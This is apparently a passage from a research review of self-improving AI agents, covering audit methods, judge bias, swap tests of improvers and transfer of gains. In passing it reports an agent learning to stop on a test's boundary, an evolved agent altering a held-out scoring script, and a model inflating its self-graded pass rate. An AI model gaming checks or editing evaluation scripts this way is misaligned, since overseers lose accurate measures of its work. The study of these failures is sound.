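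The calculation assumes that every version is equally good, that the errors in their scores are independent and follow one continuous distribution, and that the final audit (a test that played no part in the search) is right on average. Real loops usually score every version on the same tasks, so the errors tend to be correlated, which reduces the false gain. If the errors were identical, every version would get the same score and the loop would accept nothing. A rule that requires a minimum gain also changes the count. The result is a reference point for judging a reported gain, and the false gain in a given system could be larger or smaller.

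Working systems show evidence of the same effect. Athanor's developers, whose system automates research on training models, rescored 23 of their best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Selection may also help explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine gained less on the full Polyglot benchmark than on the tasks that guided its search.

### Testing on the same tasks again and again

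The simplest way to check that a gain is real is to score the final version on held-out tasks. Researchers can also run the same loop with shuffled feedback to measure how much gain selection produces by itself, or accept an edit only when its advantage is larger than noise would explain.

A standard test for that last approach looks only at the tasks on which two versions differ. Version 1 of the coding agent solved 11 bug reports that version 0 missed and failed on 3 that version 0 solved. If version 1 were no better, it would have at most a 50% chance of winning each of those 14 tasks, and the chance of 11 or more wins would be at most 2.9%. That is fairly good evidence from a single comparison, but in a loop that tried 99 useless edits, about three could look this good by luck.

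Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that an improver that sees scores from a fixed set of tasks adapts its later proposals to those tasks, which ordinary corrections for repeated testing do not allow for. Their method, REUSE, returns only the decision to accept or reject each change, so the test tasks can influence later proposals only through the sequence of past decisions. The method counts the possible sequences and divides a total allowance for error among all the comparisons that could arise. If the test tasks are a random sample that played no part in development, it guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that every accepted change is a true improvement on tasks of that kind.

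This requires much stronger evidence. With a 5% allowance for the whole run and one proposal per round, the threshold for the first comparison is at most 1.25%, so version 1 would fail. By the tenth round, with eight proposals per round and one earlier acceptance, the threshold is about one in 7.6 million, so an edit would need at least 23 wins without a loss.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on loops that improved a program for classifying forest types. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran 30 repetitions with 2,000 test examples and 30 with 10,000, and measured true performance on 50,000 other examples. Under selection rules modeled on SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve and other systems, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not improvements. REUSE reduced this to zero and finished within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

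The other rules therefore made real progress despite their false acceptances, and the main benefit of REUSE was a trustworthy record of which changes helped. REUSE would be hard to use with the small benchmarks common in agent research. By the researchers' formula, if two versions had different results on 14% of tasks, the true gain would have to be about 12 points to be reliably detected in the first round with 100 tasks, or 2.7 points with 2,000.

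### Errors that two judges share

New tasks do not help if the grader makes the same mistakes on them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng express this with a number, *λ*, for how strongly the judge that grades the final system shares the bias of the judge that guided the loop. If the errors are otherwise zero on average, then

**expected audited gain = expected true gain + *λ* × expected growth in the guiding judge's bias**

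Suppose a judge overrates confident answers, and the loop makes the agent more confident, so the judge's overrating of it grows from 2 points to 8. If the same judge grades the final test, all of the added error carries over (*λ* = 1) and the measured gain is 6 points too high. With an unrelated grader, *λ* is 0 and the error disappears.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how large this kind of error can get. As in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a model (here Qwen3-4B) graded its own answers, in this case to grade-school mathematics problems, and trained on the grades. After two rounds, Zhou compared its verdicts on 1,319 test problems with the correct answers, which had not been used in the loop. The share of answers the model passed had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were actually correct had gone from 0.21 to 0.20. In a control experiment that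 rewarded correct answers instead of the model's own approval, accuracy rose slightly and the pass rate did not inflate.

Other judges made many of the same mistakes. In one run, a Llama judge went from accepting 48% of the model's wrong answers to accepting 57%, and a Gemma judge went from 76% to 92%. A panel that passed an answer only when judges from three model families agreed still accepted 55% of the wrong ones. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee that *λ* is small.

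Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by preventing it from reasoning at length. A judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so it has little room to do so when a model is usually right. Models that could reason answered 76% to 88% of questions correctly before training, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. But developers often run self-improvement loops on tasks that their agents usually fail, where the gap can be large.

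Selecting outputs with a judge can also inflate measured gains, even without any training. On 120 programming problems, Zhou had a model write 16 solutions to each and used the judge's verdicts to choose one. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true success rate grew from 20 percentage points with one solution to 59 with 16, while the share of chosen solutions that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

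Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before using the candidate's mostly fixed the mathematics judge. In a sample of 128 problems, it then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute. This fix works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answer is easy to compare. On the programming problems, the fix made the smallest judge's gap slightly worse.

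*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes a related problem in search systems, where a model that ranks competing systems may also be part of them, choosing documents or filtering training data. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops agents and their evaluators together, had its own grader on the panel that scored its mathematical proofs. Its proofs beat those of a human-designed system when that grader was included, but scored about the same without it (4.03 and 4.08).

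In their survey of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. They find stronger demonstrated self-improvement toward the top. But programs that check results can also be wrong. In a robotics loop that ran for 123 rounds, changes repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed its target task. The check for reaching an object used a spherical boundary around it, and the agent learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

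### Equal budgets

A gain can also be real when the self-improvement loop contributed little to it. The usual check is to compare the edited agent with best-of-N sampling, in which the original agent makes *N* attempts at each task and a test or judge picks one. With three attempts and a reliable way to pick the right patch, version 0 of the coding agent would solve its 32 easy bug reports and an average of 14 of the 16 uncertain ones, for a total of 46. If an edited agent also makes three attempts per bug report, a score of 46 is no improvement. The final Darwin Gödel Machine agent also makes several attempts per task, so a fair comparison would give its starting agent the same number.

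Giving the original and final agents the same number of attempts per task tests whether the final agent is better for the same amount of computing at run time. To show that the loop's way of making changes caused the gain, a study needs a baseline with the same search budget, such as a fixed improver that makes as many proposals, or a larger search with the original system. Even when the number of proposals is equal, one improver may use far more computing for each.

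### How often studies run these checks

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also examined how often researchers do this. They searched titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, up to 17 October 2026, and found 173 records. They removed those that did not run and evaluate an improvement loop, such as surveys, position papers and pure theory, which left 114 studies. Of these, 90 call their own system recursively self-improving, and the other 24 use the idea as motivation. They recorded 30 items for each study, including its claims, its tasks and graders, and how many times it ran the loop.

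They distinguish five claims and the evidence that each needs. The percentages are for the 90 studies unless the table says otherwise:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Studies that report the main test |
|---|---|---|
| Product: the final system is better than the first | Held-out tasks, an independent grader and an equal evaluation budget | 60% used held-out tasks |
| Accumulation: gains build up over rounds | Audited scores at successive rounds | 27 of the 45 that make the claim |
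| Repeatability: the loop produces gains when run again | Two or more full runs from the same start, each audited | 22% |
| Improver gain: a later improver produces better successors | A swap test with an equal budget | 4 of the 26 that make the claim |
| Compounding: the improver gains themselves grow | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with total cost | Not measured |

Another 30% evaluated their systems on tasks only partly separate from the search, or did not explain the separation. The remaining 10% reported no evaluation beyond the tasks that guided the loop. Most studies compared their system with a baseline, but only 37% gave the baseline the same budget.

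Researchers rerun the full loop less often than they retest the final agent, probably because rerunning the loop is expensive. Testing the final agent five times shows how much its score varies, while running the loop five times shows whether the loop tends to find a better agent. In 73% of the studies, researchers ran the loop once or did not say how many times they ran it. The three Polyglot runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine do not count as audited reruns, because the researchers compared them on the tasks that had guided the search.

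The true figures are probably lower. A language-model assistant did the first round of coding, and nobody individually checked most of its entries. An independent human coder then read a random sample of 30 studies without seeing those entries. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements between the two and sided with the human in 174. One study later proved ineligible, and 22 of the remaining 29 called their own systems recursive. Among those 22, 45% used held-out tasks and 14% audited two or more reruns. These percentages are uncertain because the sample is small, but they do not depend on the assistant's judgment.

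The census covers only papers that use the phrase. For comparison, Chen, Zhu and Zheng also examined 20 well-known works, most of them from outside the search, and found similar rates, with 45% using held-out tasks and 25% using audited reruns. The codes record which tests a paper reports, so a study without a rerun may still have found a real gain.

In 24 of the 114 studies, the authors themselves reported development gains that an audit did not fully confirm, although six of those involved a baseline, a variant or a rejected candidate. In one study, an evolved agent had altered a held-out scoring script. The problem could be more widespread, because 64 of the other 90 studies do not report development and audit scores in a way that would reveal it.

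## Whether the improver itself gets better

A loop can make a weak agent much stronger even if the improver never changes. An audit of the final agent would confirm the gain, but the process would not be recursive. Recursion requires the third condition, that the improver itself gets better, and researchers need a different kind of experiment to test it.

### Measuring an improver

Chen, Zhu and Zheng define the quantity that such an experiment has to measure. Let *s* be a system that needs improving and *I* an improver that works on it with a fixed budget. Then

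***g*(*s*, *I*) = the expected gain when improver *I* starts from system *s***

An audit that played no part in the search measures the gain. It is an expected gain, an average over many attempts, because the same improver writes different edits each time. A later improver *I′* is better than an earlier improver *I*, for the system *s*, if

***g*(*s*, *I′*) > *g*(*s*, *I*)**

In the swap test on the invented coding agent, both versions started from an agent that solves 48 bug reports. In one of the two outcomes, version 0 raised that number to 50 and version 1 raised it to 56. If 50 and 56 are averages over many attempts, *g* is 2 for version 0 and 8 for version 1.

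Whether the improver has gotten better can depend on the starting system. Version 1's advantage comes from a search tool, which would help more in an agent with 2,000 source files than in one with 20. Researchers therefore have to state whether they claim the improver is better for one starting system or on average over a set they chose in advance.

### Why one run cannot show it

In a self-rewriting agent, each cycle can change the system and the improver together. Take the invented history in which the gains shrink, from 40 solved bug reports to 48, 52 and 54. Let S₀, S₁ and S₂ be the system at the start of each cycle, and I₀, I₁ and I₂ the improver that works on it. The run measures only three of the nine possible gains:

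| Starting system | Improver I₀ | Improver I₁ | Improver I₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₀, solves 40 | +8 | ? | ? |
| S₁, solves 48 | ? | +4 | ? |
| S₂, solves 52 | ? | ? | +2 |

Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this the diagonal problem. The gains on the diagonal fall from 8 to 2, but the improver may still be getting better, because the later systems have fewer easy repairs left. If I₀ would have gained only 0.5 on S₂, then I₂'s gain of 2 is four times as large. Gains can also grow when an unchanged improver reaches systems that are easier to improve. To compare two improvers, researchers need their gains on the same system, which are in the same row.

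Comparing improvers that worked on different systems with equal scores does not show which improver is better, because one system may be easier to improve. Suppose systems A and B both score 0, and every improver has an expected gain of 0.1 on A and 0.8 on B. If an earlier improver works on A and a later one works on B, their expected gains differ by 0.7, although swapping the improvers would leave the expected gain on each system unchanged. This could happen if A lacks the ability to solve the tasks, while B solves them but writes its answers in a format that the grader rejects, so a small edit to B brings a large gain.

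More runs do not help show whether the improver makes a difference, either. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove this for loops in which the state of the system, including any history that matters, completely determines the improver. In such a loop, a theory in which the improver makes no difference predicts exactly the same data as one in which it does, however many runs there are and wherever they start. Real loops involve chance, so two runs might reach the same system with different improvers. But a loop that changes its improver only through its own saved edits comes close to the condition in the proof.

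### Running a swap test

The most direct solution is the swap test, which some researchers call a paired probe or an ignition test. It measures two improvers in the same row of the table:

1. Save the earlier improver and the later one, and hold both fixed during the test.
2. Make identical copies of a starting system, or of every system in a set chosen beforehand.
3. Give each improver a copy and the same budget, and let it produce new versions.
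4. Pick one version from each improver, using only the development tasks.
5. Score the two chosen versions on held-out tasks, with an independent grader.
6. Repeat the test, and report the average difference and its uncertainty.

The two improvers can be two versions of the same coding agent. An agent that edits files can edit another agent's files as easily as its own, so version 0 can work on version 1's code, and version 1 can work on version 0's.

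Deciding what belongs to the improver and what belongs to the starting system is harder. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes that, for robots, both learners start with the same control policy and the same memory of the tasks, while the code that updates the learner and any memory of past updates move with the improver. For the coding agent, a note that one project's tests need a running database would stay with the starting system, and a note that longer search results once made the useful line hard to find would move with the improver. If solutions move with the improver, the comparison is invalid. Chen, Zhu and Zheng rejected a comparison by SwarmRSI's developers because the later improver had inherited research notes containing parts of solutions to the new tasks.

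Researchers also have to define "the same budget", since two systems can make the same number of edits but use different amounts of computing. The budget for MetaRSI, a system described below, has four separately counted parts: the text that the models process, elapsed time, computing for training, and calls to the evaluator.

If both improvers receive the same records of failed tasks, the test measures how well each one learns from them. Letting each improver collect its own records also tests how well it chooses what to try.

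### What a frozen-improver comparison shows

A frozen-improver comparison makes two full runs from the same start. In one run, the loop may change the improver. In the other, the original improver makes every edit, although the agents it edits still change. If the first run ends with a better agent, letting the improver change helped over that run.

A run that updates its improver can beat a run that keeps the original improver frozen, even if the last improver is no better than the first, because the two runs work on different systems after the first cycle. Suppose an early change to the improver happens to lead the first run to system B, where any improver gains 0.8, while the frozen run stays at system A. The first run wins, but its last improver would do no better than the original if both started from B. A run might also build a better improver and still lose because it used so much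 of its budget rewriting the improver that little was left for the task.

For someone deciding whether to build a self-rewriting agent, the frozen-improver comparison may be the more useful of the two, because it measures the total benefit of letting the improver change. Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on the Darwin Gödel Machine by having the initial agent write every edit, and reported that the full system did better. This suggests that changes to the improver led to better results within 80 iterations, but it doesn't show how much better the later agents were at editing.

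### The argument that coding and self-editing are one skill

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses its agents by their scores on coding tasks. Its developers relied on an argument, not a swap test, to connect those scores to the ability to improve:

1. The benchmark asks an agent to change the code in a repository according to a description.
2. To improve itself, the agent has to change the code in its own repository according to a description.
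3. So an agent that gets better at the benchmark gets better at editing itself.
4. So a search that favors high scores also finds better improvers, without measuring them separately.

The argument is stronger for this system than for coding agents in general, because the agent only has to carry out changes that a separate model has chosen. But for the same reason, progress on the benchmark cannot improve how that model chooses.

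Wang and colleagues, who built the Huxley–Gödel Machine in 2025, cast doubt on the fourth step. As Chen, Zhu and Zheng summarize their work, an agent's own benchmark score can diverge from the performance of its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 48 bug reports and its descendants reach 49, while another solves 44 and its descendants reach 56. A search guided by the agents' own scores would mostly edit the first. The Huxley–Gödel Machine instead guides its search by descendants' performance, which Wang and colleagues call metaproductivity. The two drops in score on the way to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent are consistent with their finding.

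The performance of an agent's descendants is a better guide than its own score for finding good improvers, but it is not a swap test. An agent may have strong descendants because it edits well or because its code was easy to improve. *Learning from Revision Consequences* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to learning from whole branches of a search, because a good starting point can make a weak improver look effective.

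*Hyperagents* challenges the second and third steps. Outside coding, a system can improve at one skill without improving at the other, as the poetry example in the first section shows, so Zhang and colleagues let their system rewrite its improver directly. This brought no advantage in coding. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the new system's score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% in 80 iterations, compared with 38.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. So the one-skill assumption may be good enough for coding, at least over a run of that length.

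### Hyperagents and imp@k

A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent and an improver, which Zhang and colleagues call the meta agent. The meta agent receives the location of the program's code, the results of earlier evaluations and the number of rounds left, and it may change any part of the code, including its own. It starts with only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. An archive stores every working version, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change the rule for choosing parents or how the researchers scored them.

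Zhang and colleagues ran a frozen-improver comparison on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, which are formulas that tell a simulated robot during training how well it is doing. Each version of the system had five runs of 100 iterations. The scores are medians on held-out test tasks, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Task | Initial agent | Improver frozen | Improver may change |
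|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting acceptance of papers | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) |
| Robot reward functions | 0.060 | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The first row exaggerates the difference. The initial agent scored zero because it did not write its answers in the required format, and even guessing "accept" or "reject" in that format would sometimes have been correct. At least three of the five frozen runs also ended at zero, so the original improver probably never fixed the format in those runs. The robot result is more informative because both versions made progress, but it is not independent of the first result. An agent that got none of a first sample of papers right did not receive a full evaluation on either task, so a formatting problem on the paper task could hold back the search on the robot task.

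To measure the improver by itself, Zhang and colleagues introduced improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent *M* starts from a task agent *A* and may produce up to *k* new task agents, from *A* or from its descendants. *M* cannot change during this process. The researchers pick the best new agent by its score on validation tasks, and then

**imp@k = test score of the chosen agent − test score of *A***

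This estimates *g*(*A*, *M*) with a budget of *k* new agents, so it allows a fair comparison of two meta agents that start from the same *A*.

In their first test, the researchers applied hyperagents from the earlier runs to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, with *k* = 50. The experienced hyperagents reached an imp@50 of 0.630, and the initial one reached 0.0. But the experienced meta agents also came with their own task agents, so the starting systems differed. Chen, Zhu and Zheng excluded the experiment from their count of swap tests for this reason, even though all the starting agents scored about zero. As the example of A and B shows, systems with equal scores may not be equally easy to improve.

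A version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November 2026 adds an experiment that answers this objection. It transfers the two parts separately:

| Part taken from the experienced hyperagents | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Comparing "neither" with "meta agent only" gives a swap test, because both start with the initial task agent and produce up to 50 new ones. The experienced improver did far better. This is one of the clearest demonstrations so far that a self-rewriting system has produced a better improver.

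How much better the improver became is less clear. The starting task agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so part of the 0.620 came from fixing a problem that the initial improver usually failed to fix. Both improvers produced the same number of agents, but they may have used different amounts of computing. The researchers chose the hyperagent from each run whose descendants had improved most, giving less weight to distant descendants, so the test covers the most productive improvers found rather than the latest ones. When the improvers could keep changing for 200 iterations on the new task, the initial one nearly caught up. Runs that began with it scored 0.610 and runs that began with experienced hyperagents scored 0.640, a difference that was not statistically significant.

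The experienced improvers had acquired two general features. They recorded scores across generations to see which changes had led to lasting gains, and they kept notes on what they had tried. In one note, an improver wrote that the latest change was an overcorrection because it had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of submissions, and it set out stricter criteria for the next version. These features help an improver decide what to change, which is the part of the job that the one-skill argument leaves out.

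### Swap tests on other systems

The selection rule in STOP resembles a swap test, because every candidate improver gets the same tasks and the same weak starting solutions. After the loop finished, Zelikman and colleagues also compared the improvers from each round on held-out tasks, again with identical starting solutions. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the self-improved improver was better than the original with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The scaffold code that does the improving can therefore get better, but only if the base model is strong enough.

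**MetaRSI.** Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, describe a system that can change its training data, its scaffold and its weights. It has three components, called operators:

- One turns the model's own attempts at tasks into checked training examples.
- One edits the scaffold.
- One trains the weights.

A scheduling agent decides which operator runs next and can rewrite how an operator diagnoses failures and proposes changes. After a series of improvements, a meta agent revises the scheduler's rules. The target model plays all these roles, so a stronger outside model cannot be the source of the gains. Ordinary code checks each proposal and decides whether to keep it, and no part of the system can change the final evaluator.

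Tan and colleagues made two copies of one released system and improved one with the original improver and the other with the updated improver. With the same budget, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. The improver gain is the difference, 2.3 points, which is nearly half of what the original improver achieved. Because both copies came from a single system, the result applies to that starting point and may not hold on average over others. The comparison also doesn't settle whether the gain holds up from round to round.

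**AIDE².** In *Recursive Self-Improvement of AI Research Agents*, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) compared an agent their system had discovered with one people had designed. Each served as the improver in the outer loop, which modifies research agents, and each had three runs from the same starting point. The two sets of runs ended at 0.780 and 0.782, and Srikanth and colleagues called the result inconclusive.

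With three runs per agent, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for either the discovered agent or the human-designed one. The two may also have performed equally well, which would be an achievement for an automated search, but three runs are too few to establish that. The result is useful mainly because positive results are easier to trust when tests that can find no difference are also published.

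*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu et al., 2026) uses written skills as both the system and the improver. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent opens when it judges them useful, and a meta-skill is a skill that explains how to improve other skills. An agent following the meta-skill looks at past attempts, finds the causes of failures in the logs, writes one or two revised skills, tests them, sends each to a separate reviewer, and decides which version to continue from. The agent can apply the same procedure to the meta-skill and rewrite any of these steps, but it cannot change the scoring.

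To judge a meta-skill *m*, Tao and colleagues have it work on several practice jobs. Each job *q* has its own starting skill, tasks and budget, and the score on that job is

***g*(*m*, *q*) = score of the skill that *m* produces − score of the starting skill**

This has the same form as *g*(*s*, *I*), with the meta-skill as the improver. The meta-skill's score is the average over all the jobs, so the loop selects directly for the ability to improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead selects for the ability to solve tasks and relies on the one-skill argument to link that to the ability to improve.

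Tao and colleagues then used the refined meta-skill to write skills for 83 tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark, with GPT-6 Luna as the base model. The agents passed 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.9% without the meta-skill's self-improvement and 56.4% with skills written by people. Every skill started from the same template, which gave no advice about the particular task, and each search could test at most four candidates, so the comparison is close to a swap test between the original and refined meta-skills.

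The 4.8-point difference is about four of the 83 tasks. As in *Hyperagents*, the budget limits the number of candidates, not the computing spent on each. Refining the meta-skill takes additional computing, although one refined meta-skill can be used for many later skills.

HMED, a method from Feng and colleagues, also revises a meta-skill, and it runs a kind of swap test inside the loop. When an agent proposes a revision because a search went badly, HMED restores the situation in which that search began, reruns the search once with the old meta-skill and once with the revised one, and compares the gains. It repeats the comparison from one additional starting point. If the revised meta-skill does better on average, it replaces the old one. Either way, HMED records what the revision changed, and the agent reads these records before proposing the next revision.

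HMED had the highest average score in all six combinations of two base models and three benchmarks. The refined meta-skill still worked after the researchers froze it and deleted all the skills it had helped write. But the method accepts a revision after any positive difference in comparisons from only two starting points. If the results are noisy, a useless revision has roughly an even chance of passing, so an individual acceptance is weak evidence that the meta-skill improved.

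### How many studies run the test

Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that 26 of the 90 studies that call their own systems recursively self-improving claim a better improver. An independent coder classified the comparisons that those studies report:

| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Swap test with a matched budget | 4 |
| Swap test without a stated matched budget | 3 |
| Evolving improver against a frozen one | 7 |
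| Another related comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

Of the 26 papers, 23 report a relevant comparison, and the proposed method wins in 22 of them. But in most of these comparisons, a method can win even if its improver never gets better. Some freeze the evaluator while the improver stays the same. Others compare two different methods, as Yin and colleagues did when they tested Gödel Agent against Meta Agent Search at a different cost.

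The count is somewhat uncertain. Two coders working independently agreed on the type of comparison for 81% of the studies they checked, but agreed on whether it was a matched improver comparison for only 72%. Half of those disagreements were only about whether a study had stated that the budgets matched. The test was also rare among the 20 well-known works that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined for comparison. Eight of them claim a better improver, but only STOP, already among the four in the table, has a matched swap test. The additional experiment in *Hyperagents* appeared after Chen, Zhu and Zheng had finished collecting papers.

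The four matched swap tests also vary in strength. STOP's result depended on the base model, while MetaRSI's favored the later improver. Sivia, which learns how to update skills, gave its original and learned updaters the same skill and the same findings about it, and the learned updater did better. MASS compared two generations of a model as workflow designers, and the later generation did better. But one model is the agent, evaluator and optimizer in MASS, and a model that helped judge the results had also written the practice tasks. Its scores from judges rose, while its scores on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat.

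There is even less evidence in robotics, where a swap test also takes machine time and wears out hardware. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reports that some robot systems change their improver's knowledge or tools, but that none of the physical studies it reviews has isolated a gain due to recursion.

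## Narrow gains and general gains

A swap test compares two improvers only on the tasks and starting systems the researchers chose, so an improver could pass it on one kind of work and be no better at any other. The fourth condition, general gains, concerns how widely an improvement applies.

How broadly a gain must generalize depends on the claim. A team that says its agent has become better at fixing bugs only needs to test it on new bug reports, but a team that says its loop could speed up AI research needs evidence from much more varied work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng use the term "scope gap" for studies that make claims about open-ended domains but test them on benchmarks that a program can score. A study can have this gap even if all its numbers are correct.

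### Four kinds of transfer

An improvement transfers when it also helps in a situation that did not shape it. Four kinds of transfer matter for self-rewriting agents, and the invented coding agent's search tool could pass or fail each one:

- **To new tasks of the same type.** The tool helps with bug reports that the loop never saw, which is what a held-out test measures.
- **To another base model.** The team replaces the language model, and the tool still helps.
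- **To another domain.** The tool helps an agent that reviews contracts or designs machine parts.
- **From solving tasks to making improvements.** The tool helps the agent write better edits to agents.

A gain that generalizes in one way may not generalize in another. For example, a prompt that works around a quirk of one model might help with every bug report but be useless with a different model. The difference between a new task and a new domain is a matter of degree, since a Rust exercise is closer to a Python bug than a legal memo is.

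### Other languages and coding benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent on Polyglot, which it had not worked on during the search. It solved 28.9% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot itself solved 30.7%, only 1.8 percentage points more than the SWE-bench agent.

Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The agent that evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent and 50.0% for the agent that evolved on SWE-bench. A Polyglot task usually means writing one file from scratch, while a SWE-bench task may require changes to several files, so SWE-bench probably exercises more of the skills needed for Polyglot than the reverse. The two searches also used different models to solve the tasks, which could explain part of the difference.

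Zhang and colleagues also ran a search on only the Python tasks in Polyglot. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python than an agent from a search on all the languages, and somewhat worse on the other languages. But it still far outperformed the initial agent there, as well as Aider, an open-source coding agent that people had developed for over a year.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports a larger gain on the search tasks. Its system builds on the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which shows the editing agent one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel version can also show it two attempts by the same agent at different tasks, which may reveal a recurring weakness, or attempts by two agents from different branches at the same task. In one case, an agent had learned to follow a task's tests strictly, matching the exact function names and error messages. An agent from another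 branch studied the first agent's successful attempt and changed its own code in a similar way. The resulting version solved a task that its branch had failed.

Both systems started from the same agent, used the small open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and had the same budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 edits. Liu and colleagues then froze each system's best agent and tested it on 60 tasks from each of two other benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro has harder problems in larger codebases, and SWE-bench Multilingual covers nine programming languages.

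| Agent | Polyglot, search tasks (%) | SWE-bench Pro (%) | SWE-bench Multilingual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 50.8 | 16.7 | 41.7 |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | 77.9 | 13.3 | 43.3 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 93.2 | 26.7 | 55.0 |

The Huxley–Gödel agent gained 27 points on its own tasks and almost nothing elsewhere. The Mendel agent gained 42 points on its own tasks, and 10.0 and 13.3 points on the other benchmarks, or six and eight more tasks out of 60. The standard error of each score is about 5 or 6 points, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few independent runs. Some transfer is likely, but its size is uncertain.

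Transfer to new Polyglot tasks is better established. The Mendel agent solved 210 of the 225 tasks in the full benchmark. Even if it solved all 60 search tasks, it must have solved at least 150 of the other 165.

### RRSI and scaffolds that fit one benchmark

*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies three reasons why a scaffold's gains often fail to transfer. An edit may contain knowledge specific to the benchmark, a version may survive because of a lucky score, and a scaffold may accumulate extra steps that raise the score mainly by using more computing.

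Their method, RRSI, addresses each cause without limiting which parts of the scaffold can change:

1. The number of separate changes allowed in a proposal shrinks as the run goes on, which makes it easier to tell which change helped.
2. A model reads each proposal before testing and rejects any that mention particular tasks or answers from the benchmark.
3. A new version must not score below the best so far by more than the measured noise.
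4. If a version uses more computing, its gain must be large enough to justify the cost.
5. The system marks parts of the scaffold that have stopped producing gains for deletion.

They tested the method with Claude Opus 4.8 as the base model. The search used 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, and the researchers kept 40 others for testing. They then ran the final scaffolds on three other benchmarks of office work. The table includes an unregularized search, meaning one without these constraints, and four earlier methods. The last column is the average over the three other benchmarks:

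| Scaffold | Legal tasks used in the search | New legal tasks | Other office benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevolved | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Unregularized search | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

The unregularized search gained 3.4 points on its own tasks and 2.0 on new legal tasks, but only 0.6 on the other benchmarks. An ordinary held-out test, using new tasks from the same benchmark, would have shown a real gain but not the failure to transfer. On the new legal tasks, all six evolved scaffolds scored between 88.5 and 89.2, so that test barely distinguished them. RRSI gained the least on its own tasks and the most on the other benchmarks.

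Part of RRSI's gain probably comes from extra computing. Its scaffold processed 2.42 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, compared with 1.56 million for the unevolved scaffold and 3.80 million for the unregularized version. Xia and colleagues did not report what the unevolved scaffold would score with 2.42 million tokens.

A second concern is that a model graded the legal tasks and at least two of the other office benchmarks, so a scaffold could raise its score by writing in a style that the grader scores highly. To test this, Xia and colleagues ran another search on engineering design tasks, which are graded by simulators. The score rose by 4.9 points on the benchmark used in the search and by 4.3 points on a different engineering benchmark.

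In all these runs, unchanged copies of Claude Opus 4.8 diagnosed the failures and proposed the edits. The results are therefore evidence of general gains in solving tasks, but they do not show that the improver got better.

### Another base model

Developers replace base models often, so a loop's gains would not build up for long if each new model wiped them out. In the available tests, scaffolds kept helping after a change of model, but by very different amounts:

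| System and benchmark | Base model | Initial scaffold (%) | Evolved scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in search) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (used in search) | 68.3 | 78.3 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0 | 75.0 |
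| RRSI, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Gemini 3.5 Flash (used in search) | 64.6 | 78.7 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 11.2 | 14.6 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more than the model used in the search. The initial scaffold may have limited the newer model, since it scored no better with that scaffold than its predecessor had. Flash Lite gained only 3.4 points, probably because most of the tasks were too hard for it with any scaffold.

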